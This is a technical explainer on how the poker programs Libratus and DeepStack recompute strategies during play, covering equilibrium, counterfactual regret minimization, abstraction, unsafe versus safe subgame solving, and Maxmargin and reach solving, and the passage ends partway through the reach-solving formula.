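# Continual re-solving and nested subgame solving in Libratus and DeepStack

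## What are Libratus, DeepStack and the game they play?

Libratus and DeepStack are computer programs that play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player version of the most popular form of poker. They were the first programs to beat professionals at it, DeepStack in matches at the end of 2016 and Libratus in January 2017. Programs had already beaten the best humans at checkers, chess and Go, but those are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole board. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and the search methods that work well in chess fail when part of the position is hidden. For most of the preceding two decades, poker programs therefore worked out a complete strategy in advance and looked it up during play.

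Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. Ten researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, including Matej Moravčík, Martin Schmid and Michael Bowling, built DeepStack. During a hand, both programs compute a new strategy for the part of the game that remains. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, call their method nested subgame solving, and Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, call theirs continual re-solving. The methods are closely related, though the groups developed them independently at about the same time. A subgame is everything that can still happen after a given sequence of bets and public cards, for all the private cards the players might hold. Re-solving means computing a new strategy for a subgame during play. DeepStack re-solves at every decision, while Libratus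 does so mostly in the second half of a hand and before that plays from a strategy computed in advance.

### The game

In poker, "hand" means both the cards a player holds and one complete deal. A deal starts with two forced bets. The dealer puts in the small blind, which is 50 chips in the research version, and the other player puts in the big blind, which is 100 chips. Each player receives two private cards, and the first round of betting, the preflop, begins. Three public cards are then placed face up on the table for the second round, the flop. A fourth public card starts the third round, the turn, and a fifth starts the last round, the river. If neither player has given up by the end of the river, both show their cards, and the pot goes to whoever can make the stronger five-card combination from their two private cards and the five public cards. The players then swap the role of dealer.

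On their turn, a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's wager) or raise (match it and add more). When there is no wager to match, the last two are called checking and betting. "No-limit" means that a raise can be any whole number of chips, from a minimum set by the previous wager or the big blind up to everything the player has left (an all-in bet). Each player starts with a stack of 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, and unlike in ordinary poker, both stacks are reset to 20,000 before the next deal. This convention, known as Doyle's Game after the professional Doyle Brunson, makes every deal an independent sample of the same game, so researchers can average results over thousands of deals. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which research groups had played their programs against each other since 2006, adopted these stakes in 2010.

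The usual measure of such a game's size is its number of decision points. A decision point is a situation as the player to act sees it, defined by that player's two cards, the public cards and the betting so far. All the hands the opponent might hold belong to the same decision point, since the player cannot tell them apart and has to act the same way against all of them. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted 6.4 × 10^161 decision points in the no-limit game. Limit hold'em, where bets have a fixed size and each round allows at most four of them, has 3.19 × 10^14. Many decision points in both games differ only in which suit is which, and merging them leaves 2.8 × 10^160 for no-limit and 1.38 × 10^13 for limit. Most papers compare 10^161 with 10^13, which takes one number from each count. The mismatch hardly matters, because no-limit is larger by a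 factor of about 10^147 on either count.

The cards account for rather little of that. Johanson also counted the combinations of private and public cards that one player can face in each round, after merging equivalent suits:

| Round | New cards | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Preflop | two private cards for each player | 169 |
| Flop | three public cards | 1,286,792 |
| Turn | one public card | 55,190,538 |
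| River | one public card | 2,428,287,420 |

These numbers are the same in limit and no-limit. The rest of the game's size comes from the betting. In the 2009 competition, the blinds were $1 and $2 and the stacks were $400, which is also 200 big blinds, and the game had about 1.4 × 10^48 decision points. The 2010 competition multiplied the blinds and stacks by fifty. This changes almost nothing for a human player, but it raised the number of decision points by more than a hundred orders of magnitude because players could bet many more whole-dollar amounts.

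### Equilibrium and exploitability

A strategy, in the technical sense, gives a probability to every available action at every decision point. Poker players need to randomize because someone who bets only with strong cards reveals them by betting, and someone who bluffs all the time will soon get called.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could gain by switching to a different one while the other stays put. Write $u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$ for what player $i$ wins on average with strategy $\sigma_i$ when the opponent plays $\sigma_{-i}$. An equilibrium $\sigma^*$ then satisfies, for both players,

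$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) = \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}^*).$$

Heads-up poker is also zero-sum, meaning one player wins whatever the other loses. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) use rock-paper-scissors to explain what an equilibrium strategy guarantees in two-player zero-sum games. The equilibrium is to choose each gesture a third of the time, and no opponent can do better than tie against it on average. An equilibrium strategy in heads-up poker is also unbeatable on average, as long as the players take turns as dealer so that neither keeps the better seat.

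Libratus and DeepStack both aim for equilibrium play and, with small exceptions, don't try to find and exploit a particular opponent's habits. Exploiting a habit means leaving the equilibrium, which gives the opponent something to exploit in return. An equilibrium strategy can still win at poker. In rock-paper-scissors it only breaks even on average, because no choice is a mistake against it, but in poker many choices are mistakes, and an opponent who makes them loses money even if the equilibrium player doesn't notice them.

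No program reaches an exact equilibrium in a game of this size, so it helps to have a measure of how far off a strategy is. Its exploitability is how much more it loses to a perfect counter-strategy than an equilibrium strategy would lose. With $BR(\sigma_i)$ for the opponent's best response to $\sigma_i$, Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, write it as

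$$\text{exp}(\sigma_i) = u_i(\sigma^*) - u_i(\sigma_i, BR(\sigma_i)).$$

If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to play paper every time. That wins half the games and loses a quarter, so at a dollar a game the player's exploitability is 25 cents a game.

Poker researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), where a hand is one deal. At blinds of 50 and 100, one mbb is a tenth of a chip. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb when posting the big blind and 500 when posting the small blind, or 750 mbb/hand on average. Moravčík and colleagues note that professionals regard 50 mbb/hand as a sizable winning margin. Researchers use the same unit for match results and for exploitability, but the two can differ greatly. A match result depends on the opponent, so a program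 can beat every opponent it has met and still be highly exploitable, meaning that a perfect counter-strategy would beat it by a wide margin.

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a strategy for limit hold'em with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand. They chose a threshold of 1 mbb/hand by imagining someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years. Below that threshold, even this player could not conclude with 95% confidence that the strategy was imperfect. The same calculation gives the dealer an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand, which is why the guarantee above requires the players to take turns as dealer. Nobody can compute a perfect counter-strategy for the full no-limit game, let alone an equilibrium, so exact exploitability figures come from smaller poker games.

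### Counterfactual regret minimization

Both programs compute their strategies with versions of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). CFR repeatedly plays the game against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, for every action at every decision point. An action's regret measures how much better the player would have done by taking that action.

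Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, use rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a game to illustrate regret matching, a rule that plays each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 dollar better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 dollars better. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are therefore 0, 1 and 2, and the probabilities for the next game are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have been 1 dollar better and paper 2 dollars better, so the total regrets become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

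CFR for poker usually changes one detail. It compares each action with the average value of the player's current mix of actions, where the example compares it with the single action that happened to come up. In the second game above, the mix earns −1/3 on average against rock, so the amounts to add would be 1/3, 4/3 and −2/3. One iteration of the basic algorithm then runs like this:

1. Start from the current strategies of both players. In the first iteration every action is equally likely.
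2. At each decision point, work out what each action would earn if both players followed their current strategies from there on.
3. Subtract the average value of the current mix, and add the difference to that action's regret.
4. Set the new probabilities in proportion to positive regret. If no action has positive regret, make them all equal again.

After the last iteration, the algorithm returns the average of all the strategies it has played. The final strategy is generally not a suitable substitute, because strategies can change sharply between iterations, and an action that belongs in the equilibrium mix may have negative regret and zero probability on a given iteration.

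The word "counterfactual" refers to a weight in step 3. For player $i$, decision point $I$ and action $a$, the average regret after $T$ iterations is

$$R_i^T(I,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)\left(u_i(\sigma^t|_{I \to a}, I) - u_i(\sigma^t, I)\right).$$

The difference in brackets, from step 3, is the value of always choosing $a$ at $I$ minus the value of the current mix there. The factor $\pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to $I$. It leaves out the player's own choices, as if the player had been trying to reach $I$. A counterfactual value is likewise what a player can expect with a given hand at some point in the game, assuming the player tried to get there. Without this assumption, the algorithm would learn nothing about situations that its current strategy avoids, including those it should be reaching.

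Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points, so the algorithm can handle each decision point on its own. If both players' average regret falls below ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of decision points, which is a problem in a game as large as no-limit hold'em.

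Two variants of CFR are common in work on poker. Monte Carlo CFR samples parts of the game in each iteration instead of going through all of it. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has long looked bad is used again as soon as it proves useful. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ for limit hold'em and needed 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. Strass (2026), in the lecture *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation*, still states that CFR converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games where players never forget what they knew, and warns that only weaker results hold outside zero-sum games.

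### Solving a smaller game instead

Standard CFR stores two numbers for every action at every decision point. Johanson calculated that this takes 523 terabytes of memory for limit hold'em, which Bowling and colleagues reduced to about 17 terabytes with compression. No-limit hold'em would take about 10^138 yottabytes (a yottabyte is roughly 10^24 bytes), which is too much for any future hardware to store.

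Before 2017, the standard approach was to build a smaller game that resembled the real one, called an abstraction, and solve it in advance. The program then played the real game by matching each situation to its nearest counterpart in the abstraction. A strategy for the whole game computed before play, usually by solving an abstraction, is called a blueprint.

Action abstraction reduces the number of bet sizes. The right response to a bet of $101 is almost the same as the right response to a bet of $100, so the smaller game might allow bets only in steps of $100, or only bets of half the pot, the whole pot and all-in. A real opponent may well bet $150. Researchers call a bet whose size is missing from the solved game an off-tree action. The older programs treated it as one of the nearby sizes, which is called action translation. This does little harm when the bet is $101, but the right response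 to $150 can differ quite a bit from the right response to either $100 or $200.

Card abstraction does the same for the cards by grouping similar hands, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, into buckets. The program then plays every hand in a bucket the same way. Zinkevich and colleagues, working on the limit game, sorted the preflop hands into ten buckets of equal size by their chances of winning, with a bonus for hands whose prospects were more variable. They split each bucket into ten again on the flop, turn and river. This reduced the game from 3.19 × 10^14 decision points to 5.73 × 10^7. They also found that finer buckets produced stronger programs, which gave researchers a reason to solve larger and larger abstractions.

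No-limit games have to be compressed far more. Moravčík and colleagues estimate that 10^160 situations are reduced to around 10^14, and they think the lost detail is the likely reason such programs stayed behind human experts. In 2015 a team of professionals beat one of these programs, Claudico, by 91 mbb/hand. Luck may have affected that single match, but a different kind of test also suggests that such programs were weak. With full access to a program's probabilities, researchers can search for ways to beat it. This test found ways to win more than 3,000 mbb/hand from each of four programs that had entered the annual competition, whereas folding every hand loses 750 mbb/hand. Human opponents cannot see those probabilities, so the figure does not predict results in actual play, but it does suggest how far these blueprints were from equilibrium.

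A blueprint has to spread its detail over every hand that might come up, but a hand in progress follows only one path. By the turn, four public cards are on the table, two rounds of betting are over, and the rest of the hand is small enough to solve with every private hand kept distinct. Some programs before Libratus and DeepStack tried solving the rest of the game near the end of a hand, and most assumed that the opponent had been playing according to the blueprint.

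## Why can a poker position not be solved on its own?

Apart from a few details such as castling rights, the best move in a chess position doesn't depend on how the pieces reached their squares or what either player could have done earlier. Programs for such games can therefore split a game into parts, solve each part separately and join the solutions. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) shows how much this helps by comparing checkers with limit hold'em. Checkers, with 5 × 10^20 states, had been solved by 2007, while limit hold'em, with about 9 × 10^17 (counting the cards of both players), was still unsolved six years later. Nobody knew how to split a game with hidden information and be sure that the joined strategy was an equilibrium.

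The best play from a given point in a poker hand can depend on what the opponent could have earned by playing differently earlier.

### Subgames and public states

Every subgame starts from a public state, which is what both players can see. In poker it consists of the cards on the table and the betting so far.

A poker subgame can't start from a single deal the way a chess subgame starts from a single position. If a program holds two kings and the opponent holds two sevens, the program can't tell this deal apart from one in which the opponent holds two aces, so both deals belong to the same decision point. A strategy computed for the first deal alone would use information that the program doesn't have. The formal definition therefore requires that if a state belongs to a subgame, so does every state that can follow it and every state that either player can't tell apart from it. A public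 state in chess contains only one possible position, which is why *Student of Games* (2021) treats the subgames of perfect-information games as a special case of this definition.

A poker subgame starts from many possible deals, so solving it requires knowing how likely each deal is. A player's range is the probability distribution over the hands that player may hold at a public state. Different ranges can call for quite different play, even with the same cards on the table and the same betting. Ranges are hard to determine. Moravčík and colleagues describe the problem as recursive, because what the opponent's bets reveal about their cards depends on how they play, which depends on what they know about the program's cards and how the program's bets reveal them.

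### The Coin Toss game

Brown and Sandholm use a small game called Coin Toss to show how one part of a game depends on another. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only Player 1 sees the result. Player 1 then chooses Sell, which ends the game with a payment that depends on the coin, or Play, which lets Player 2 guess the result. Player 2 can also forfeit instead of guessing, which is never a good idea but matters below. The table gives Player 1's winnings in dollars, which equal Player 2's losses.

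| Coin | Sell | Play, then Player 2 guesses heads | Play, then Player 2 guesses tails | Play, then Player 2 forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +0.50 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tails | −0.50 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The question is how Player 2 should guess. Let $q$ be the probability of guessing heads, with no forfeits. Playing a heads coin then earns Player 1 an average of $1-2q$, and playing a tails coin earns $2q-1$. A Player 1 who knows $q$ will pick the better action for each side of the coin, and so earns

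$$V(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0.5,\; 1-2q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(-0.5,\; 2q-1) = \left|q - \tfrac{1}{4}\right|.$$

Player 2 should therefore guess heads 25% of the time, which holds Player 1's average winnings to zero. Player 2 can't do better, because Player 1 can always sell and break even on average. Always guessing heads would let Player 1 win an average of 75 cents a game by selling heads and playing tails, and always guessing tails would let Player 1 win an average of 25 cents.

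Player 2 guesses tails so often because of the payoffs in the Sell column. Player 1 can sell a heads coin for 50 cents, so Player 2 can let Player 1 make 50 cents by playing it. Selling a tails coin costs Player 1 50 cents, and Player 2 has to make sure that playing it costs at least as much.

If we swap the two Sell payments, so that selling heads costs 50 cents and selling tails earns 50 cents, the same calculation gives $|q - \tfrac{3}{4}|$, and Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The subgame after Play still has the same two possible coins, guesses and payoffs, yet a Player 2 who kept guessing heads 25% of the time would now lose up to 50 cents a game. In general, if selling heads is worth $s$ and selling tails is worth $-s$, for $s$ between −1 and 1, Player 2 should guess heads with frequency $(1-s)/2$. Because $s$ appears nowhere in the subgame, Player 2 can't work out this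 frequency from the subgame alone.

Poker has the same structure on a much larger scale. If a program calls too few bets on the river, the opponent can profit by staying in on the turn with weak hands they would otherwise fold, then bluffing with them on the river. How often the program should call depends partly on what those hands could have earned elsewhere, including in parts of the game that this deal will never reach.

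The Sell and Play branches also depend on each other. In Brown and Sandholm's full version of the game, Sell leads to a second subgame, and the 50 cents is only Player 1's expected payoff from it. If Player 2 changes strategy there, the value of selling changes, and the best way to guess after Play may change too.

### Unsafe re-solving

A program with a blueprint has some information about the rest of the game. The most obvious way to use it is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far, work out their ranges from that assumption, and solve the subgame with those ranges. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving.

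"Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games" uses a deliberately poor blueprint strategy for the game Coin Toss as an example. In the blueprint, Player 1 plays three quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins, and sells the rest. When Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses heads half of the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. Against this strategy, Player 1 earns nothing on average by playing a heads coin and 50 cents by playing a tails coin. Player 1's best response is to sell every heads coin and play every tails coin, which earns an average of 50 cents a game. An equilibrium strategy for Player 2 would hold Player 1 to an average of zero, so the blueprint's exploitability is 50 cents a game.

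Unsafe re-solving then tries to improve Player 2's strategy after Play:

1. Find how often each coin would reach this point under the blueprint. For heads this is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and for tails 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. Apply Bayes' rule, which here means dividing each number by their sum, 5/8. The coin is heads with probability 60% and tails with probability 40%.
3. Solve the subgame as a game of its own, in which chance picks heads 60% of the time. Guessing heads earns Player 2 an average of 20 cents, guessing tails loses 20 cents and forfeiting loses a dollar. The solution is to guess heads every time.
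4. Use this solution in place of the blueprint.

If Player 1 follows the blueprint, re-solving helps Player 2, who goes from losing about 6 cents a game to winning about 19. But it also makes Player 2's strategy more exploitable. A Player 1 who sells every heads coin and plays every tails coin now wins 75 cents a game, up from 50.

The problem is in step 3, where the algorithm treats the 60% as fixed because Player 1's choice between Sell and Play lies outside the game being solved. In the real game, the 60% depends on that choice, which Player 1 is free to change.

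### Starting from an equilibrium does not help

Unsafe re-solving can go wrong even when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. In a Coin Toss equilibrium, Player 1 chooses Play equally often with heads and with tails. If Player 1 ever chooses Play, Player 2's best estimate after seeing it is a 50% chance of heads. Either guess then earns zero on average, so any mix of the two guesses correctly solves the subgame. An algorithm may well return "always guess heads", which loses 75 cents a game to an opponent who adapts.

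Burch and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses first, in secret, and the subgame begins when Player 2 has to choose. If Player 1 picks each gesture a third of the time, all three give Player 2 an expected payoff of 0, so a solver might settle on rock every time. Player 1 can then switch to paper and win every game. Always playing rock changes Player 1's counterfactual values, which are the payoffs Player 1 can expect after choosing each gesture. At the equilibrium they are all 0, but against constant rock they are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors.

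Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) use this example in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* to show that the method can fail even when a game has only one equilibrium and one such subgame, as rock-paper-scissors does when played in this order. The failure therefore can't always be explained by a program combining the early part of one equilibrium with the late part of another, as it might in a game with several. Player 2's equal mixture keeps Player 1 from gaining by changing an earlier choice. When the solver holds that choice fixed, the equal mixture does no better for Player 2 than any other strategy, so the solver may return a different one.

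Even a blueprint very close to equilibrium can lead to a re-solved strategy far from it. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a version of matching pennies in which Player 2 secretly picks a side first. Player 1 wins one unit if both pick heads, two if both pick tails and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both players pick heads two thirds of the time. If the blueprint has Player 2 picking heads slightly more often than that, the re-solved strategy for Player 1 is to pick heads every time, and if slightly less often, it is to pick tails every time.

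Coin Toss and rock-paper-scissors are extreme cases because Player 1 has no decisions left once the subgame begins. In most poker subgames the opponent can still bet, raise and fold, so a strategy that always does the same thing will usually lose money within the subgame, and the solver will avoid it. Ganzfried and Sandholm show that if every strategy with an exploitability above ε in the whole game also has an exploitability above δ within the subgame, then solving the subgame to within δ gives a strategy within ε of equilibrium overall. They admit that this result is "somewhat trivial" and leave open how well poker satisfies the condition. But Burch and colleagues found that in Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game with a six-card deck, unsafe re-solving turned a nearly exact equilibrium into an exploitable strategy however long it ran. Their method is safe because it also limits what the opponent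 can gain by entering the subgame.

### How early poker programs used it

Poker researchers encountered this problem long before they could solve it. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues divided limit hold'em into a model of the early betting and several models of the later rounds, and solved them separately before play. One of their programs assumed that every private hand was equally likely at the flop, whatever the players had bet. Another estimated these probabilities from the solution to the early model. The team recognized that finding the correct probabilities would normally require solving the whole game, which would defeat the purpose of dividing it. Even so, they found that the first program played surprisingly well.

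GS1, a limit hold'em program by Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm, did part of its computation during play. It played the preflop and flop from a precomputed strategy, then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand and solved a simplified version of the last two rounds. A news report, *Computer poker program sets its own Texas Hold'em strategy* (2006), says GS1 outperformed the two leading commercial programs in tests at Carnegie Mellon but was not yet as good as the best humans.

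GS1's early strategy ignored all betting after the flop. Gilpin and Sandholm (2007) acknowledge in *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* that this left it vulnerable to slow-playing, which means betting a strong hand weakly at first to win more later. It would also distort the Bayes' rule step, which would count the weak early bets as evidence of a weak hand. Their next program, GS2, used a three-round model that estimated the effect of river betting. Solving this model took six days and 70 gigabytes of memory, but GS2 used only the first two rounds of the solution. From the turn onward it computed a new strategy, usually in under a minute, because there were too many combinations of cards and bets to prepare for each in advance.

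Ganzfried and Sandholm were the first to use the approach in a competitive program for no-limit hold'em. Their program re-solved only the river, when each player can hold any of 1,081 private hands. Earlier programs had treated the two players' ranges as independent, although the players can't both hold the same card. Ganzfried and Sandholm excluded pairs of hands that share a card, and they did so without looking up the blueprint separately for every pair, which would have taken too long during play.

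In one example, the program reaches the river with a ten and an eight that have not formed a pair. Roughly a quarter of all possible hands are weaker on that board. But according to the blueprint, an opponent with any of those hands would never have played this way so far, so the program calculates that it has no chance of winning a showdown. It checks about 74% of the time and bluffs the rest of the time. If the opponent's earlier play doesn't match the blueprint, the program has misjudged its hand, and the river computation can't correct the error.

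Ganzfried and Sandholm knew that the method had no general guarantee, but it improved their program's results against strong opponents. It also reduced some of the errors caused by action translation. Suppose the pot is 5,000 chips, each player has 17,500 left, and the opponent bets 10,000. If the blueprint contains only bets of 5,000 and 17,500, the program may treat the bet as 5,000. After calling, it would calculate with a pot of 15,000 and 12,500 left for each player, when the real figures are 25,000 and 7,500. A bluff is less likely to work in the larger pot because the opponent gets better odds to call. Re-solving on the river starts from the real pot and stacks, but it still has to take the opponent's range from the blueprint, which gives the probability that each hand would bet 5,000 or 17,500, but not 10,000.

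## How can part of a strategy be recomputed without making the whole easier to beat?

Unsafe re-solving goes wrong because it treats the opponent's range as fixed, when the opponent can change it. Burch and colleagues found a way to re-solve a subgame without knowing that range. Their method needs one number for each hand the opponent might hold, which is the amount the opponent could have earned with that hand against the old strategy. If the opponent can't earn more with any hand against the new strategy, they gain nothing from the change, whatever range they bring to the subgame.

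As in Coin Toss, Player 2 is the one who re-solves below, and Player 1 is the opponent.

### The gadget game

Let $\sigma_2$ be Player 2's blueprint and $I$ a hand that Player 1 may hold at the start of the subgame. The counterfactual best-response value, $CBV^{\sigma_2}(I)$, is that hand's counterfactual value when Player 1 plays perfectly against $\sigma_2$ from there on. In Coin Toss, a hand is a side of the coin. Against the poor blueprint from the last section, playing a heads coin is worth 0 and playing a tails coin is worth 50 cents.

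The method then runs as follows:

1. Calculate $CBV^{\sigma_2}(I)$ for every hand Player 1 might hold. These numbers are the alternative payoffs.
2. Deal both players' hands at random, in proportion to how likely the cards and Player 2's own earlier choices make each combination. Player 1's earlier choices don't count. Heads and tails are therefore equally likely in Coin Toss, where unsafe re-solving used 60% and 40%.
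3. Let Player 1 look at their hand and choose between the alternative payoff, which ends the game, and entering the subgame.
4. If Player 1 enters, play the subgame by the normal rules. It can distinguish more hands and include more bet sizes than the blueprint did.
5. Solve this whole game for an equilibrium, for example with CFR.
6. Use Player 2's half of the solution in the real hand and throw away Player 1's half.

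The game in steps 2 to 4 is the gadget game, and Brown and Sandholm call the method Resolve. The added opening choice gives Player 1 control of their range again. Suppose Player 2 always guesses heads, the strategy that unsafe re-solving produced. Player 1 then takes the alternative payoff with a heads coin and enters the subgame with every tails coin to collect a dollar. Player 2 can do better, so always guessing heads no longer solves the game.

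The extra choice adds almost no computing time. In tests on Leduc hold'em, Burch and colleagues found their method about 0.1% slower than unsafe re-solving.

### Why exploitability cannot rise

Player 1 can always take the alternative payoff, so each hand earns at least that much in the gadget game. Player 2 can always play the blueprint in the subgame, and against it no hand earns more by entering than its alternative payoff, because step 1 defined that payoff as the most the hand could earn there. In equilibrium, every hand therefore earns exactly its alternative payoff, and no hand can earn more by entering.

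The real game has no opening choice, but the conclusion still holds. Every hand Player 1 can hold in the subgame is worth no more than it was against the blueprint. This limit carries back, step by step, to the start of the deal. Where Player 1 acts, they take the best of several options, none of which has gained value. Where Player 2 acts or cards are dealt, Player 1 gets an average of the possible outcomes, with the same weights as before because Player 2's strategy outside the subgame hasn't changed. The most that Player 1 can win from the whole game therefore hasn't risen, so Player 2 is no more exploitable than before.

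This argument applies to any subgame, so a program can re-solve whichever one a deal reaches. The resulting strategy is still safe when we include all the subgames the program would have re-solved on other deals. But the argument requires that Player 2 can still play the blueprint in the gadget game. If the re-solved subgame leaves out some of the blueprint's bets, Player 2 may no longer be able to keep every opposing hand from earning more than its alternative payoff.

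The argument also assumes exact values and an exact solution, and a real program has neither. Burch and colleagues bound the damage. Suppose the stored values fall short of the true best-response values by at most $\epsilon_S$ for each hand, and the solver gets within $\epsilon_R$ of equilibrium in the gadget game. With $N$ possible hands for Player 1, exploitability then rises by at most

$$(N-1)\,\epsilon_S + \epsilon_R.$$

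### A way to save storage

Resolve began mainly as a way to store a strategy in less space. After solving a game, a program can keep its strategy for the early part and one value per hand at the start of each subgame, then delete the rest. When play reaches a subgame, the program solves the gadget game to rebuild a strategy that is as safe as the deleted one but may differ from it.

Burch and colleagues tried this on the same nearly exact Leduc hold'em equilibrium that unsafe re-solving had made exploitable. They deleted the strategy for the whole second betting round and rebuilt it from the stored values. The error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of CFR iterations, as expected from the theory. With unsafe re-solving, the error levelled off at around 0.08 chips per hand.

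The same idea can save memory while a program is still solving the game. In each iteration of an algorithm called CFR-D, the program solves the subgames one at a time, uses their values to update the strategy for the early part, and discards the solutions. Burch and colleagues calculated that CFR-D could solve limit hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes, whereas a complete strategy takes up more than 200 terabytes. But CFR-D is slower, because halving the error takes about sixteen times as much work, compared with four times for ordinary CFR.

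They also tested whether Resolve could improve a bad strategy. They computed one for Leduc hold'em with a crude card abstraction, in which, for example, a player holding a jack can't tell whether the public card is a queen or a king. This strategy was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving the second round using Resolve, with every card distinct, reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe re-solving gave 0.39. Unsafe re-solving did better than Resolve, by about 0.004 chips per hand, when the opponent kept playing the original strategy.

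### Rewarding improvement

The improvement in Leduc hold'em was partly luck, because Resolve only requires the new strategy to be no worse. In Coin Toss, let $h$ be the probability that Player 2 guesses heads and $t$ the probability of guessing tails, with a forfeit otherwise. Playing a heads coin earns Player 1 $1-2h$, and playing a tails coin earns $1-2t$. Resolve accepts any strategy that keeps the first number at or below 0 and the second at or below 0.5, which means

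$$h \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad t \ge \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The blueprint passes, even with its forfeits. So does every mix without forfeits in which Player 2 guesses heads between 50% and 75% of the time. Against any of these strategies, Player 1 does best to sell heads coins and play tails coins, which earns $0.75-t$ on average. This ranges from 25 to 50 cents, depending on which solution the solver returns.

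Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, gave the solver a reason to choose. They measured how much worse off each of Player 1's hands becomes, and called the smallest of these amounts the subgame margin. For a single hand, with $\sigma_2^S$ as the new strategy in the subgame, the margin is

$$M(I) = CBV^{\sigma_2}(I) - CBV^{\sigma_2^S}(I).$$

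Resolve keeps every margin at zero or above, while the newer method, Maxmargin, makes the smallest margin as large as possible. *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (Ha, 2016), a thesis by one of Maxmargin's inventors, writes both as linear programs. The constraints are nearly identical, but Resolve has nothing to maximize, so any strategy that satisfies them is a solution.

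CFR can't solve a linear program directly, so Maxmargin uses its own gadget game. This game subtracts each hand's alternative payoff from everything Player 1 can win with that hand, and it removes the option to decline. Player 1 also picks the starting hand instead of receiving one at random. Player 1 will pick the hand with the smallest margin, so Player 2 has to focus on raising that margin.

The two margins in Coin Toss are $2h-1$ for heads and $2t-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for tails. Without forfeits, they are equal at $h = 5/8$, where both are 25 cents. Playing tails now earns Player 1 only 25 cents, and Player 1's best response earns 37.5 cents on average.

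A larger margin can also guarantee a larger drop in exploitability. If Player 1's best response to the new strategy enters the subgame with hand $I$, exploitability falls by at least the smallest margin times $\pi_{-1}(I)$, the probability that the cards and Player 2's choices lead to that hand. In Coin Toss, Player 1's best response enters with a tails coin, which comes up half the time, so the guaranteed drop is 12.5 cents, exactly the drop from 50 to 37.5. If the best response stays out of the subgame, a better strategy inside it doesn't change exploitability.

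Ha reports a test on Nyx, which came second in a no-limit event at the 2014 computer poker competition. The team re-solved about 2,000 river subgames with 10,000 iterations of CFR+ each. Maxmargin produced much larger margins than Resolve, and unsafe re-solving produced negative ones on average. This is expected because only Maxmargin tries to enlarge the margin. The margins alone don't measure how exploitable the whole program was.

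### Gifts

Maxmargin still lets Player 1 win 37.5 cents in Coin Toss, while an equilibrium strategy would allow nothing. One reason is that it defends against heads more than it needs to. It holds the value of playing a heads coin to −25 cents, but Player 1 can sell that coin for 50 cents and so has no reason to play it for less. Player 2 could let the value rise to 50 cents without losing anything, and guess tails more often.

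Many poker hands are like this. Brown and Sandholm's example is a two and a seven of different suits, often considered the worst starting hand, which a good player folds at once. An opponent who still holds it on the turn has already made a mistake, so re-solving can make the hand a little more valuable there as long as folding it at the start remains the better choice.

Their name for the size of such a mistake is a gift. Suppose Player 1 took action $a'$ at an earlier decision point $I'$. The gift is the value of the best action there minus the value of the one taken:

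$$g(I',a') = CBV^{\sigma_2}(I') - CBV^{\sigma_2}(I',a').$$

Reach solving adds up the gifts along the way to each hand and raises that hand's alternative payoff by the total. In terms of margins,

$$M_r(I) = M(I) + \sum_{I' \cdot a' \sqsubseteq I} g(I',a'),$$

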